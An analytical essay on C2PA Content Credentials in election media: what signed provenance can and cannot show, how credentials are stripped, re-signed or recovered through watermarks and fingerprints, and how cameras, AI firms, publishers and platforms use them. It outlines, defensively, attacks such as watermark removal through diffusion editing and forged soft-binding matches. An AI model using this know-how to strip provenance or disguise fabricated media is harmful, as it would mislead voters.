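### Three gaps between provenance and truth

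A signer can make a false assertion. The campaign could describe its forty-second video as the candidate's complete remarks on the hospital and sign that description with its own key. The credential would validate, because a validator compares hashes and cannot check whether the remarks are complete. Assertions that software writes automatically are usually harder to falsify than those a person types. For example, the editing program records the cut, so a campaign that wanted to hide the cut would have to make it in another program first.

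A recording can also mislead when every assertion in its credential is true. The campaign could dress twenty staff members as nurses and seat them behind the lectern. The phone would correctly sign the time, the place and the kind of device, but the credential would not record the staging, which happened before filming began. A tight crop can hide an empty hall. An opponent could slow the recording to three-quarters speed so that the candidate sounds drunk. The editing program may record the change of speed, but a viewer would have to find that entry in the history and work out that it explains the slurring.

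Finally, genuine footage can appear under a false caption, which the signature doesn't cover. Two days after the 2026 midterms, Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show People In Melbourne Celebrating 2026 Democratic Midterm Wins* (2026) traced a clip of a cheering Australian crowd to the 2022 football World Cup. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, on authentic visuals in a false context. The versions with edited video were no more credible than false text or still images, but they could mislead people when other users endorsed them. A false story apparently doesn't need video to persuade people, so authenticating the video solves only part of the problem.

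### Documents that perform acts and documents that give evidence

Diplomatics offers a way to predict when these gaps matter. It traditionally studied two kinds of documents (Duranti, 2004). Dispositive documents perform an act, as when a royal grant transfers land or a will disposes of an estate. Probative documents give evidence of an act already completed, as a receipt does for a payment.

It makes little sense to ask whether a governor's order closing the county hospital is true. A voter needs to know whether the governor issued it and whether anyone has altered the text, and can check both with a signature from the governor's office. The governor may have lacked the power to close the hospital, or may have since withdrawn the order, but origin and integrity largely establish what the document is. Who made the decision matters less, because an order can be the governor's in law even if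 an aide thought of it. Duranti recalls that Charles II of England answered a mocking epitaph by saying that his words were his own but his actions were his ministers'. Diplomatics therefore separates juridical truth from historical truth.

The woman's phone video is useful as evidence of what the candidate said, but it does not carry out an act, as a charter did. Knowing who signed the video establishes much less about what the candidate said than knowing who issued a charter establishes about the transaction. Duranti quotes MacNeil's remark that diplomatics nurtured a belief that people could learn about an inaccessible past by examining its documentary traces. That inference was fairly safe for a charter, which was part of the transaction and came from an office that followed fixed rules. It is less safe for a video shot by a bystander, who follows no such rules.

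Much political media is neither a decree nor a bystander's video. In another presentation that year, Duranti (2004) added two categories, supporting and narrative records, to the original pair. One file can also both perform an act and record an earlier event. When the campaign publishes a video in which the candidate says "We will keep the county hospital open", it makes a promise to voters, and its signature is excellent evidence of that promise. The same video is misleading evidence of what the candidate said at the rally, because it leaves out the condition the candidate attached.

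Signed provenance should therefore be strongest for official communications, where voters mostly want to know who issued them, and weakest for eyewitness footage, where voters want to know what happened. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 challenge that conclusion.

### An altered photograph from the White House

On 22 January 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest at a Minnesota church. Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted the same picture, altered to show tears running down her face, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, and Vice President JD Vance reposted it. When CBS News asked about the alteration, the press office sent a link to a post in which spokesman Kaelan Dorr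 wrote, "The memes will continue." NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the altered image as highly realistic, with nothing on it to indicate a change.

A perfect credential, with the White House's signature and a complete editing history, would have shown viewers that the White House released the picture, that someone had altered the face, and that an earlier photograph existed. If the credential included a thumbnail of that photograph, viewers could also have seen the difference. They still would not have known whether Levy Armstrong cried at some other moment, or why the White House changed her face.

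This assumes that the White House wanted to record the edit. If its staff had altered the face in a program without C2PA support before signing the image, the credential would still have validated, and viewers would have seen an official origin and no sign that the tears were fake.

A signature would have shown that the White House published the image, which is what signatures are suited to show. The case is therefore consistent with the view that signatures work best for official communications, although it looks like a counterexample. The signature would not have shown how Levy Armstrong behaved, which matters to anyone who takes the image as evidence of an event. Dorr treated it as commentary by calling it a meme. A voter can't tell from a signature whether the signer intends an image as evidence or as commentary, and people are likely to take a realistic photograph of an arrest as evidence.

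Knowing that a picture came from the government would not have helped a voter choose between the two either, since Noem's unaltered version also came from the government. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day. Her video was more useful to a voter who wanted to know how she had behaved than the White House's signature would have been.

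### The Texas advertisement

In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the US Senate in Texas, released an advertisement called "King James". In it an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewrites the Bible and delivers a monologue that Talarico never gave. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) compares the script with the record:

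- The fake Talarico begins, "In the beginning, God was nonbinary." Talarico has said that God is nonbinary, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender.
- He says that God created six genders. The claim goes back to a 2021 legislative debate in which Talarico discussed variations in human chromosomes.
- He calls himself "a Christian who hates Christianity". Talarico did once say this, but the advertisement omits his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus' teachings so radical.

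A perfect credential would have shown voters that Paxton's campaign released the advertisement, that AI generated the speaker, and that nobody had changed the file since. Voters could already tell who released it, because Paxton appears at the end and says he approved the message. The disclosure of AI would be more useful. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that, of 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 per cent had no disclosure.

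However, "AI-generated" describes the whole performance without separating the words Talarico has used from those the campaign altered. Even if the credential listed the script as an input, a voter would need the 2021 debate and the other original remarks to tell them apart. Disclosure may not undo the harm. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people can keep their negative feelings about a politician even when they recognize an advertisement as synthetic.

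Two other advertisements against Talarico show that the way a video was made is a poor guide to whether its content is true. In a March advertisement from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), an AI-generated Talarico read out his old social media posts. PolitiFact (2026) found that the posts were real, although the footage was not. The NRSC included an AI disclaimer and said that he was reading "his own words", but its transcript also has him adding remarks between the posts, such as "So true, so true."

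The other advertisement came from Paxton and used genuine clips. In one, Talarico says, "I love the trans children." The Dallas Observer traced it to a 2023 podcast whose host had asked him to name something he loved other than family or friends. He answered with the trans children who had come to the state capitol the day before. An accurate credential for this clip could show that a camera recorded a real speaker and that the footage was cut, without any use of AI. Both advertisements used real quotes to mislead, but a voter who took "captured by a camera" as a sign of fairness would trust Paxton's more than the NRSC's.

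### Old footage presented as new

On 5 November 2026, an account on X posted a three-minute video, captioned "BREAKING", of Heather Adams, the district attorney of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, describing fraudulent voter registrations. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Prove 2026 Massive Voter Registration Fraud Scheme in Pennsylvania* (2026) showed that Adams had spoken on 25 October 2024 and that the case had ended more than six months before the 2026 midterms.

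If someone had signed the recording in 2024 and obtained a trusted time-stamp, any viewer could have seen that the video was two years old. The signature could also have shown that Adams's office had issued the statement. But even a perfect credential would not have shown how the investigation ended, or that her figure of 60 per cent for fraudulent applications was preliminary and covered only the applications that detectives had finished checking.

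A credential's date shows when footage was shot only if someone signed the footage at the time. ProPublica found that a Fox News segment on protests in Portland, Oregon, aired on 4 September 2025, presented scenes from 2020 as current. C2PA did not exist in 2020, so the cameras could not have attached Content Credentials. If Fox had signed the finished segment, the time-stamp would correctly have read September 2025. The day after the broadcast, President Trump said that something he had seen on television had led him to consider sending the National Guard, though ProPublica could not establish which broadcast he had watched.

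Accurate information about a source can also fail to correct what a presenter says. On 28 September, Fox played a clip of Oregon's governor calling troops unnecessary, then showed scenes of a violent confrontation. An anchor wished aloud that the governor could see the pictures. A small box on the screen showed that the footage came from Illinois, and a credential icon would have been another small label beside it.

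### Eyewitness video against official accounts

Signatures may be weakest for eyewitness footage, but that is not a reason for voters to prefer signed official statements. After federal immigration officers shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, administration officials said that he had approached officers with a handgun and violently resisted them. *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) reports that bystander video appeared to contradict some of their statements. Nobody doubted where the official account came from, but its known origin did not make it more reliable.

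Signatures from the bystanders' phones would have helped in one respect, by making it harder to dismiss the videos as fabricated or altered. That matters when the person filming is a stranger and the government disputes the footage. Several recordings from different positions can give similar protection without signatures, and they also show what one camera missed.

Neither would have settled a dispute over what a video means. An ICE agent had shot and killed Renee Good in the same city earlier that month. WRTV's *Bystander videos highlight Trump administration’s pattern of deception in Minneapolis* reports that video shows her turning away from the agent as he fired the first shot, but that the dispute over her intent may never be resolved. When the Washington Post published a frame-by-frame analysis, The Federalist (2026) called it propaganda. The two publications disagreed about what the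 frames meant, which a hash comparison cannot resolve.

### Accountability and partisan trust

Proponents can reply that a signature is useful even on a false statement, because it identifies who must answer for it. Young and colleagues list "digital accountability" among the uses of provenance. Suppose a reporter obtains the woman's full recording and publishes it beside the campaign's forty-second version. If the campaign signed its version, it can't plausibly claim that an opponent removed the condition about the state's share. Voters can hold the omission against the campaign, and reporters can check its next video more carefully.

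This argument is good where being caught would harm the signer, but weaker where the signer is willing to openly take responsibility for the deception. The White House posted the image of Levy Armstrong from its own account and then defended it. The Independent, citing the Washington Post, reported that at least six videos from the Department of Homeland Security had misrepresented where or when the events in them took place. Mediaite's *Trump White House Defends Misleading DHS Propaganda Because They Are ‘Banger Memes’* reported that the White House defended the videos as engaging. Paxton put his own face and name on "King James".

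The law added little pressure in Paxton's case. Texas was the first state to restrict deepfakes in campaign advertising, but Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* notes that its law covers only state races, not the US Senate. A signature can prove who released an advertisement, but someone else has to impose any penalty, which may happen too late to matter. Fox, for example, added an editor's note about the 2020 footage at least two weeks after the broadcast.

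Partisans also trust different signers. In 2019, Duranti described a public sphere in which a reputation as a trusted source carries little, if any, weight, but a reputation may carry great weight with one party and none with the other. If trust in the content depends on trust in the signer, a valid credential from Paxton's campaign could reassure his supporters and put off Talarico's without showing either group whether the monologue was fair.

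The reaction to the "King James" advertisement supports the objection but also shows what attribution can achieve. The Advocate called the ad "literally fake", while Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) said that Paxton was using Talarico's own words against him. Yet both outlets reported that Paxton's campaign was behind the ad and that AI had generated the speaker, and a credential would have recorded both facts. They disagreed about whether a speech assembled from a politician's altered remarks still counts as his own words.

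## How credentials are removed and when they can be recovered

A voter can consider who signed a video only if the credential is still attached when the video arrives. Premise 3 assumes that it is, but deleting a credential is much easier than forging one. An opponent would need the campaign's private key to forge its signature on the official video, but no key is needed to delete the credential, and people often do so without noticing.

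The claim lists the hash of every assertion, so if someone deletes only the record of the cut, a validator finds that an assertion is missing. But the list is part of the credential, so removing the whole credential also removes the list, and nothing in the remaining picture and sound shows that a credential existed. C2PA acknowledges that its design "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of credentials. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) calls such removal trivial.

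### Accidental loss and deliberate stripping

Much of the loss is accidental. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file among the causes. Suppose the campaign emails its official video to a local newspaper, whose old publishing system saves a smaller version without the credential. A reader forwards that version through a messaging app, which compresses it again, and her brother takes a screenshot of it. The screenshot would lack the credential even if the newspaper and the app had preserved it, because his phone made a new file from what was on the screen.

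Other people strip credentials on purpose. The maker of the fabricated clip might remove a credential that identifies it as AI-generated. An opponent might remove the campaign's credential from the official video and sign the file again with different assertions, which Nemecek and colleagues call a re-signing attack. Stripping can also protect a journalist who is in danger and whose certificate could identify them. In that case, C2PA suggests that the news organisation replace the journalist's credential with one that contains the same information but is signed by the organisation.

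A validator can't determine why a credential is missing. Its result depends only on what is left in the file:

| What happened to the official video | What a validator finds |
|---|---|
| Someone deleted one assertion | A credential with a missing assertion, which fails |
| A platform re-encoded the video but kept the old credential | A sound signature, but a hash that does not match the video |
| Someone deleted the whole credential | No credential |
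| Someone recorded the video from a screen | No credential |
| Someone replaced the credential with a new one | A credential that may pass, with a different signer |

If an editor later uses a stripped copy in another video, the new credential can record only that this ingredient had none.

*Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that displays such results for images as colours. Red means that the hash does not match or the chain of trust is broken. Orange means that the app found no credential, the certificate has expired, or the app could not read the data. A platform that compresses an official photograph but leaves the old credential in place would therefore cause a red warning, while a forger who deletes the credential from a fake would get the milder orange one. The Arizona photograph could get the same colour as that fake if its certificate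 has expired.

### Looking up a stored copy

C2PA's remedy for removed credentials is to keep a copy elsewhere and use a soft binding, either a watermark or a fingerprint, to find it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* explains that a watermark carries little information but can survive long enough to lead to a fuller record.

For a removed credential to be recoverable, the campaign has to prepare before it releases the video. Its editing program puts an invisible watermark containing an identifier into the picture and records the identifier in the credential. It then computes a hash of the video, called the hard binding, and signs the credential. The watermark has to be added before the hash is computed because it changes the picture. Finally, the program sends a copy of the credential to an online store, which C2PA calls a manifest repository.

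Suppose a voter later receives a copy without the credential. Under C2PA's scheme for recovery, the lookup could go as follows:

1. The voter's software finds no credential in the file.
2. It looks for a watermark of a type on C2PA's list and reads the identifier.
3. It asks the stores it knows, or first asks a directory which store to use.
4. The store returns the reference numbers of any matching credentials. There may be none, or several.
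5. The software downloads a credential and checks its signature and certificate.
6. It hashes the voter's copy and compares the result with the hard binding in the recovered credential.
7. If the hashes differ, it can compare a fingerprint of the copy with one stored in the credential, to see whether the two at least look alike.

A lookup can also start from a fingerprint of the voter's copy. The software either computes the fingerprint itself or uploads the copy for the store to compute it. This works even if the campaign never added a watermark, but the store must already have a fingerprint of the original.

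The same method can expose a substituted credential. If an opponent replaced the campaign's credential but left the watermark, the software could retrieve the original credential and show that the two differ. An opponent who also replaced the watermark could direct the lookup to a false history. C2PA argues that the viewer would notice the wrong signer, but that is likely only if the viewer knew that the original carried the campaign's own identity assertion.

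### What a match on a re-encoded copy means

When a platform has compressed the voter's copy, step 6 will fail even if step 5 succeeds. The recovered credential is genuine, but it describes the file the campaign signed. The evidence that the voter's copy still has the same content comes from the watermark or the fingerprint, and both are designed to tolerate change.

Suppose an opponent uses AI to alter only one second of the official video, so that the candidate says "We won't keep the county hospital open". The watermark survives in the rest of the video, so the lookup finds the campaign's genuine credential, and a poorly designed display would put the campaign's name above a sentence the candidate never spoke. The fingerprint check might not help, because so little of the picture has changed. If the hard binding had been intact, validation would have failed at once.

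The fingerprint check is better at catching a watermark copied onto an unrelated picture, because that picture will not resemble the stored one. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) likewise recommends using fingerprints to reinforce watermarks, which can be stripped or forged.

If a recovered credential has a thumbnail or names the campaign, a voter can still use it to look for the official version of the video and compare it with the copy they have. The lookup usually can't supply the official version, because the store keeps the credential but not necessarily the video itself.

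### Microsoft's sixty combinations

The 60 combinations that Young and colleagues worked through, 20 of which gave high confidence, assume favourable conditions. The company that generates and signs the media also adds a watermark and keeps linked databases of credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, so a checking service can use all three methods together. The credential check has three possible results:

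- the credential is present and the hash matches;
- the credential is present but the hash does not match;
- there is no credential.

The watermark check and the fingerprint check each have five possible results, including a failed connection and a stored credential that has gone missing. There are 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations, and the researchers identified 60 that could occur.

High confidence here means that the file is the one that was signed and that nobody has changed the assertions. In 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations, the file still has a valid credential and its hash matches, so the other two checks make no difference. In the remaining four, the file has no attached credential or one that does not match, but a watermark leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file exactly.

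The four cases of recovery cover only copies that lost their credential while the data under the hash stayed the same. They don't cover compressed copies, crops or screenshots, because the hash has changed. A platform that doesn't alter the picture may still break the match if it deletes the location and other ordinary metadata, since C2PA recommends including metadata in the hash. So a voter can use the watermark to trace a typical social media copy back to the campaign's credential, but not with high confidence.

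Of the other 40 combinations, the researchers rate ten as low confidence and eighteen as lowest, and they conclude that nothing can be asserted from the remaining twelve. In one low-confidence case, the watermark and the fingerprint both lead to a stored credential, but the hash does not match. The file could be a compressed copy of the official video or the version with the altered sentence. Young and colleagues would therefore keep such results from the public, or at least have services distinguish them clearly from high-confidence ones. They would make the results available to forensic investigators, who can compare files and look for other evidence.

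C2PA is more permissive. In one of its examples, someone spreads a screenshot of an AI-generated picture of a flooded monument. A browser reads the watermark, retrieves the credential, displays the Content Credentials icon and labels the picture AI-generated. Young and colleagues would rate that match as low confidence, because a screenshot can't have the original's hash. The label is right in this example, but if the browser skipped the fingerprint check, a forger could get a genuine photograph labelled AI-generated by copying the watermark onto it. Young and colleagues' caution seems justified for political media in the last days of a campaign, when there is little time to correct a mistake.

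The 60 combinations are not equally likely, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no useful match until more media carry credentials.

### How well watermarks survive

Watermarks survive ordinary handling better than deliberate attempts to remove them. The watermark that Nemecek and colleagues used remained detectable in images they had compressed, cropped or degraded. But Young and colleagues cite recent research, including the winning entry in a competition on removing invisible watermarks, that achieved near-perfect removal with minimal damage to images and sound.

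Editing with AI can remove a watermark even if nobody intends it. Many image editors use a diffusion model, which adds random noise to a picture and then reconstructs a clean version from the result. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, explain why this is hard on watermarks. Write *x* for the watermarked picture, *n* for the noise, and *a* for a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the edit gets stronger. The editor first computes

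√*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *n*.

If *a* is 0.25, the picture and its watermark are reduced to half their strength, and noise is added at about 87 per cent of its full strength. The model then rebuilds a natural-looking picture. It can restore the candidate's face because it has learned what faces look like, but it tends to smooth away the watermark, a faint pattern that natural pictures lack. A supporter who asked such an editor only to brighten a rally photograph could lose the watermark along with the credential.

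The results tables in Qi and colleagues' paper are hypothetical, so their analysis offers an explanation but no measurements. However, Young and colleagues cite a separate 2025 study in which diffusion editing broke watermarks designed to withstand conventional distortions.

Voters need a public detector to look up credentials, but attackers can use the same detector to learn which changes defeat it. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening their detectors to the public.

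### "Extraordinarily difficult to remove"

California's AI Transparency Act sets a higher standard of durability than these methods meet. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the act would require providers of AI generators, from August 2026, to put a hidden disclosure in their output and to offer users a visible one. Both must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. From January 2027, a platform that hosts AI generators may not knowingly offer one that omits these disclosures.

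A Content Credential alone is far from "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, since a screenshot removes it. A visible label is only slightly harder to remove, because novices can do it too. An invisible watermark comes closest, since it may be extraordinarily difficult for an ordinary voter to remove, but a skilled attacker can remove it more easily, and it is unclear from the phrase which of them matters.

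Young and colleagues object that the law calls for something technically infeasible. The law's qualification about feasibility partly answers this objection, because a provider could probably comply by using a good watermark, even if an expert could still remove it. But a voter who has heard that the law makes AI disclosures permanent may well take a fabricated clip for a real recording because its disclosure has been removed.

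### Running a credential store

No single body runs the stores. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes one service, which finds credentials through a watermark called TrustMark. C2PA expects news organisations and makers of watermarking tools to run others, and a publisher can keep a private store so that credentials can be recovered after old software strips them. Young and colleagues call for more research on whether to combine the stores or keep them separate. Separate stores avoid giving one company control, but a voter's software has to find the right one, and the only copy of a campaign's credentials may go offline if the campaign stops paying for its store after the election.

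Storing and searching fingerprints takes a lot of space and computation. If a store keeps one for every frame, the official video alone needs 1,200 at 30 frames a second, plus more for the sound. Because different pictures can share a fingerprint, Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches, which requires storing thumbnails too. In a hypothetical store of 100 million fingerprints, where two unrelated pictures match once in ten million comparisons, a single search would return ten false matches on average.

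An attacker can also create a false match deliberately. C2PA's security considerations describe a forger who makes a picture whose soft binding matches a genuine picture's, so that viewers see the genuine picture's credential beside the forgery. The forger can also deposit a misleading credential that viewers will then retrieve for the genuine picture. Both attacks depend on getting a credential into a store, so a store that accepts deposits from anyone is riskier than one that a newspaper keeps for its own photographs.

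Looking up credentials in a remote store can reveal what people are viewing. C2PA warns that the store's operator could record viewers' internet addresses, which could endanger people in countries that prosecute them for what they view. Software can ask permission before each lookup or send it through a trusted intermediary, but the intermediary then learns what the viewer is looking at. Origin Lens checks attached credentials on the phone. If it finds none, it automatically sends the image to an outside service to look for a watermark.

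If the woman who filmed the rally deletes the credential from her video because it shows where she stood, a watermark could still lead a stranger to a stored copy of the credential that includes the location. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* therefore recommends that soft bindings, such as watermarks, be optional and that creators learn about the trade-offs of credential stores.

Awan and Collomosse propose replacing the exact location with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. The woman could prove, for example, that she filmed within a chosen distance of the county hospital without revealing exactly where. In tests on a laptop, a location proof took 0.64 seconds to create and 0.22 seconds to check. C2PA has no standard assertion for such proofs yet, and the method would protect her only if no store still held the original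 credential.

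## Who signs, preserves and displays credentials

A watermark or a stored copy can bring back a credential only if somebody signed the file in the first place. Suppose the woman at the rally gives her phone video to a local newspaper, which trims it and posts it on a social media platform. For a voter to see the video's whole history, five things have to happen:

1. The phone signs the recording.
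2. The newspaper's editing program keeps the phone's credential and adds its own.
3. The newspaper's publishing system sends out the file with a working credential.
4. The platform preserves the credential.
5. The voter's app or browser displays it.

If each of the five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the voter sees the history in about 33 per cent of cases (0.8⁵). Making one step perfect raises the figure only to 41 per cent. If four steps never failed but the other worked 1 per cent of the time, the voter would see the history in only 1 per cent of cases.

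The newspaper can shorten the chain by signing the finished video itself. Only the last three steps then matter, and if each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all three succeed about 51 per cent of the time. But the voter has to rely on the newspaper's word, rather than the phone's signature, as evidence that a camera recorded the scene.

### Cameras, phones and editing software

In July 2026 the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, published a list of products and organisations that use Content Credentials. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have all released cameras that can sign photos, but most are high-end models, and Canon offers its system specifically to news organisations (IPTC, 2026). Signed video is newer, and the first camcorder to attach Content Credentials, Sony's PXW-Z300, came out in 2025.

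Bystanders mostly film on phones. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced for Google that the Pixel 10 phones were the first whose built-in camera app signs every photograph. In May 2026, Google said that the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 would start signing video within weeks (Weatherbed, 2026, *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone*). Samsung's Galaxy S25 attaches credentials to images edited with AI, which helps identify altered pictures but doesn't help authenticate ordinary recordings. IPTC's list includes no Apple product, and Apple's Reference Image mode works outside C2PA's trust system. If the woman filmed the rally on an iPhone, her video would most likely have no credential.

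Phone makers have only a weak commercial reason to change this, because few people are likely to choose a phone for its ability to sign what it records. The makers pay for the engineering and risk embarrassment like Nikon's, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who watch the video later.

Newsroom editing software is a further obstacle. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a Japanese article on wartime disinformation, reports that Adobe Premiere supports Content Credentials but that other editing tools, particularly specialist news tools, do not. A broadcaster also needs support in the systems that store, play out and encode its footage, because one incompatible machine is enough to lose the camera's credential.

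With the right equipment, a video can carry credentials all the way from camera to viewer. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* describes a demonstration by CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union in which a Sony camera signed the footage, Premiere preserved the credential, the broadcaster's own tool signed the finished video, and a special player checked the credentials for the viewer. In September 2026, Sony and Reuters demonstrated a similar process for footage that editors receive almost live (Sony 2026). Both demonstrations used selected equipment, so they don't show how often ordinary newsrooms can do this.

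### AI generators

AI companies sign far more consistently than phone makers. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach Content Credentials to media their systems generate. Signing is easier for them because they usually control the servers that generate the media. They also had a political reason to start, because regulators wanted safeguards against deepfakes and the companies offered them such markers.

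Some AI-generated media still lacks signed credentials. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) found that OpenAI's video generator Sora attached credentials in the consumer app but not in the version for software developers. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its generator marks images with an ordinary photo metadata field that has no signature to protect it.

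OpenAI and Google both announced further commitments on 19 May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) made three changes:

- OpenAI passed C2PA's conformance programme, which should make its credentials easier for platforms to recognize.
- It began adding SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to its images, and extended this to audio in July.
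- It released a public tool that looks for both signals in an uploaded file.

At launch, the tool recognized only media from OpenAI's own systems. If it finds no signal, it reports no conclusion, because someone may have removed the signals. That is the right policy, but it means the tool cannot show that a recording is genuine.

Google added a check for Content Credentials to its Gemini app and promised to add it to Search and Chrome in the following months. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had already put SynthID watermarks on more than 100 billion images and videos. Google also dropped its plan for a separate website where people could check for SynthID, so voters may have to use one of Google's AI products to look for the watermark.

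### News publishers

IPTC has measured how often credentials survive on news sites. Its monitoring project collects up to 20 recent articles from each site and examines each article's main image. On 1 November 2026 it analysed 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries. Only 0.54 per cent, or about 40 images, had a Content Credential (IPTC, *Metawatch*, 2026).

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) finds few credentials, and they seldom come from cameras. In the July run, 15 of 6,845 images had one. OpenAI held the signing certificate for six of them, IPTC itself for four, Adobe for three and the design company Canva for two. The four IPTC images came from its own website. No press photograph on the news sites had a camera's signature, so a reader there was more likely to find a credential on a picture made with an OpenAI tool.

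The survey does not cover video. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) says the survey usually can't show whether a publisher never attached metadata or a delivery system removed it. The share of images with credentials has risen since July, but 40 images are too few to establish much of a trend.

Publishers have also been losing much simpler information for years. Only about one image in ten carried any of the captions, credits and other details that IPTC's older photo standard provides for. Publishing systems often discard this data when they resize an image. A determined publisher can fix this. None of USA Today's images carried a credit in a 2019 survey, and 95 per cent did in one of IPTC's 2026 runs. But over four runs in 2026, eighteen publishers went from some metadata to none, twice as many as went from none to some.

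Several public broadcasters have begun to sign their content. France Télévisions signs its daily news programme as a single video file. According to IPTC (2026), a Japanese broadcaster said at an October conference in Tokyo that it had used C2PA in production for a year. Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has started by signing photographs on its website and plans to add sound and video. Readers can open a "cr" mark on the picture to see where it came from.

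Suspilne received a grant from BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, which paid for two signing cameras and for services to transfer and process the photographs. SSL.com provided the certificates for free. A local newspaper would normally have to pay for all this itself. IPTC estimates that a publisher's identity certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the total cost to come from fitting signing into the newsroom's systems. Most of the newspaper's readers can't see the resulting credentials, and platforms may strip them from the files.

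Even a publisher that signs its media may deliberately remove the earlier history. IPTC advises news organisations to remove every credential just before publication and attach a new one containing only the information they are willing to vouch for. It calls this "clean slate stamping" and recommends it until more tools can redact sensitive details properly. The method protects people who cannot safely be named, but voters never receive the signature from the phone that captured the media.

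IPTC also keeps a list of verified news publishers. It confirms that each organisation publishes news but does not judge how good or truthful that news is. Software that follows the Creator Assertions Working Group's rules must support the list, so a voter who used such software to check the newspaper's video could see that a listed publisher had signed it.

### Governments and campaigns

In October 2026 the British government began attaching Content Credentials to some of its digital content, in a trial due to last a few weeks. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* tells readers, journalists and fact-checkers to use free tools such as Adobe's Inspect to confirm that an item came from government. A voter who sees a government video in a social media feed would therefore have to doubt it, save the file and upload it to another website, and the platform may already have removed the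 credential.

The announcement also overstates what the credentials can do when it claims they will help readers check that content "has not been misleadingly altered". A validator can detect a change but, as IPTC points out, cannot determine whether it was malicious or innocent.

One US election office, the Arizona secretary of state's, ran the pilot whose photograph later failed validation. IPTC's July list includes broadcasters, camera makers, software companies and platforms, but no party, candidate or campaign. The list is selective, so some campaigns may be signing their videos, but this is clearly not an established practice.

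Campaigns often omit even a plain statement that they used AI. Rogelberg reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found no disclosure in more than 70 per cent of the AI-made videos it had identified by October 2026. Rogelberg put spending on AI-made advertisements in the midterms at $137 million by that point. A disclosure is usually a line of on-screen text that is easy to add, so campaigns that leave it out are unlikely to volunteer a signed record of their editing.

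A campaign that routinely signs its media can more easily disown an impersonation. But reporters could also see from the credential on the 40-second official video that an editor cut it from a longer recording. The campaign would face that drawback immediately, whereas the benefit depends on voters seeing signatures often enough to notice when one is missing. The campaign also could not get its identity certificate onto IPTC's list, which is open only to news publishers.

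### Social media platforms

A platform can read a credential, keep it in the file, or display it to users, and it may do one without the others. Andy Parsons, who directs Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

In October 2025 the Washington Post generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a valid Content Credential, and uploaded it to eight major platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see the notice. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

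The same month, Indicator published the results of a larger test. Over three weeks it had posted AI-generated images and videos 516 times on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or about 33 per cent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports improvement on every platform except Instagram. An analysis of the results, IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), explains many of the failures by the kinds of marking that each platform looked for:

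| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Content Credentials from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's ordinary metadata |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's credentials and Meta's metadata, but not Google's credentials |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's metadata |
| TikTok | About a third | Some AI content, but not Meta's metadata |
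| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some images with Meta's metadata, but apparently no Content Credentials |

LinkedIn labelled everything from two of the three companies and nothing from the third, so it scored about two-thirds. Pinterest missed Google's images because Google and OpenAI used different versions of the standard. Such failures are fairly easy to fix. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it."

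These tests all used AI-generated media, so they do not measure what happens to a signed camera recording, which is what matters for the woman's video. The Post's result is still a bad sign for her, because a platform that discards a credential during processing probably does so whatever the credential contains.

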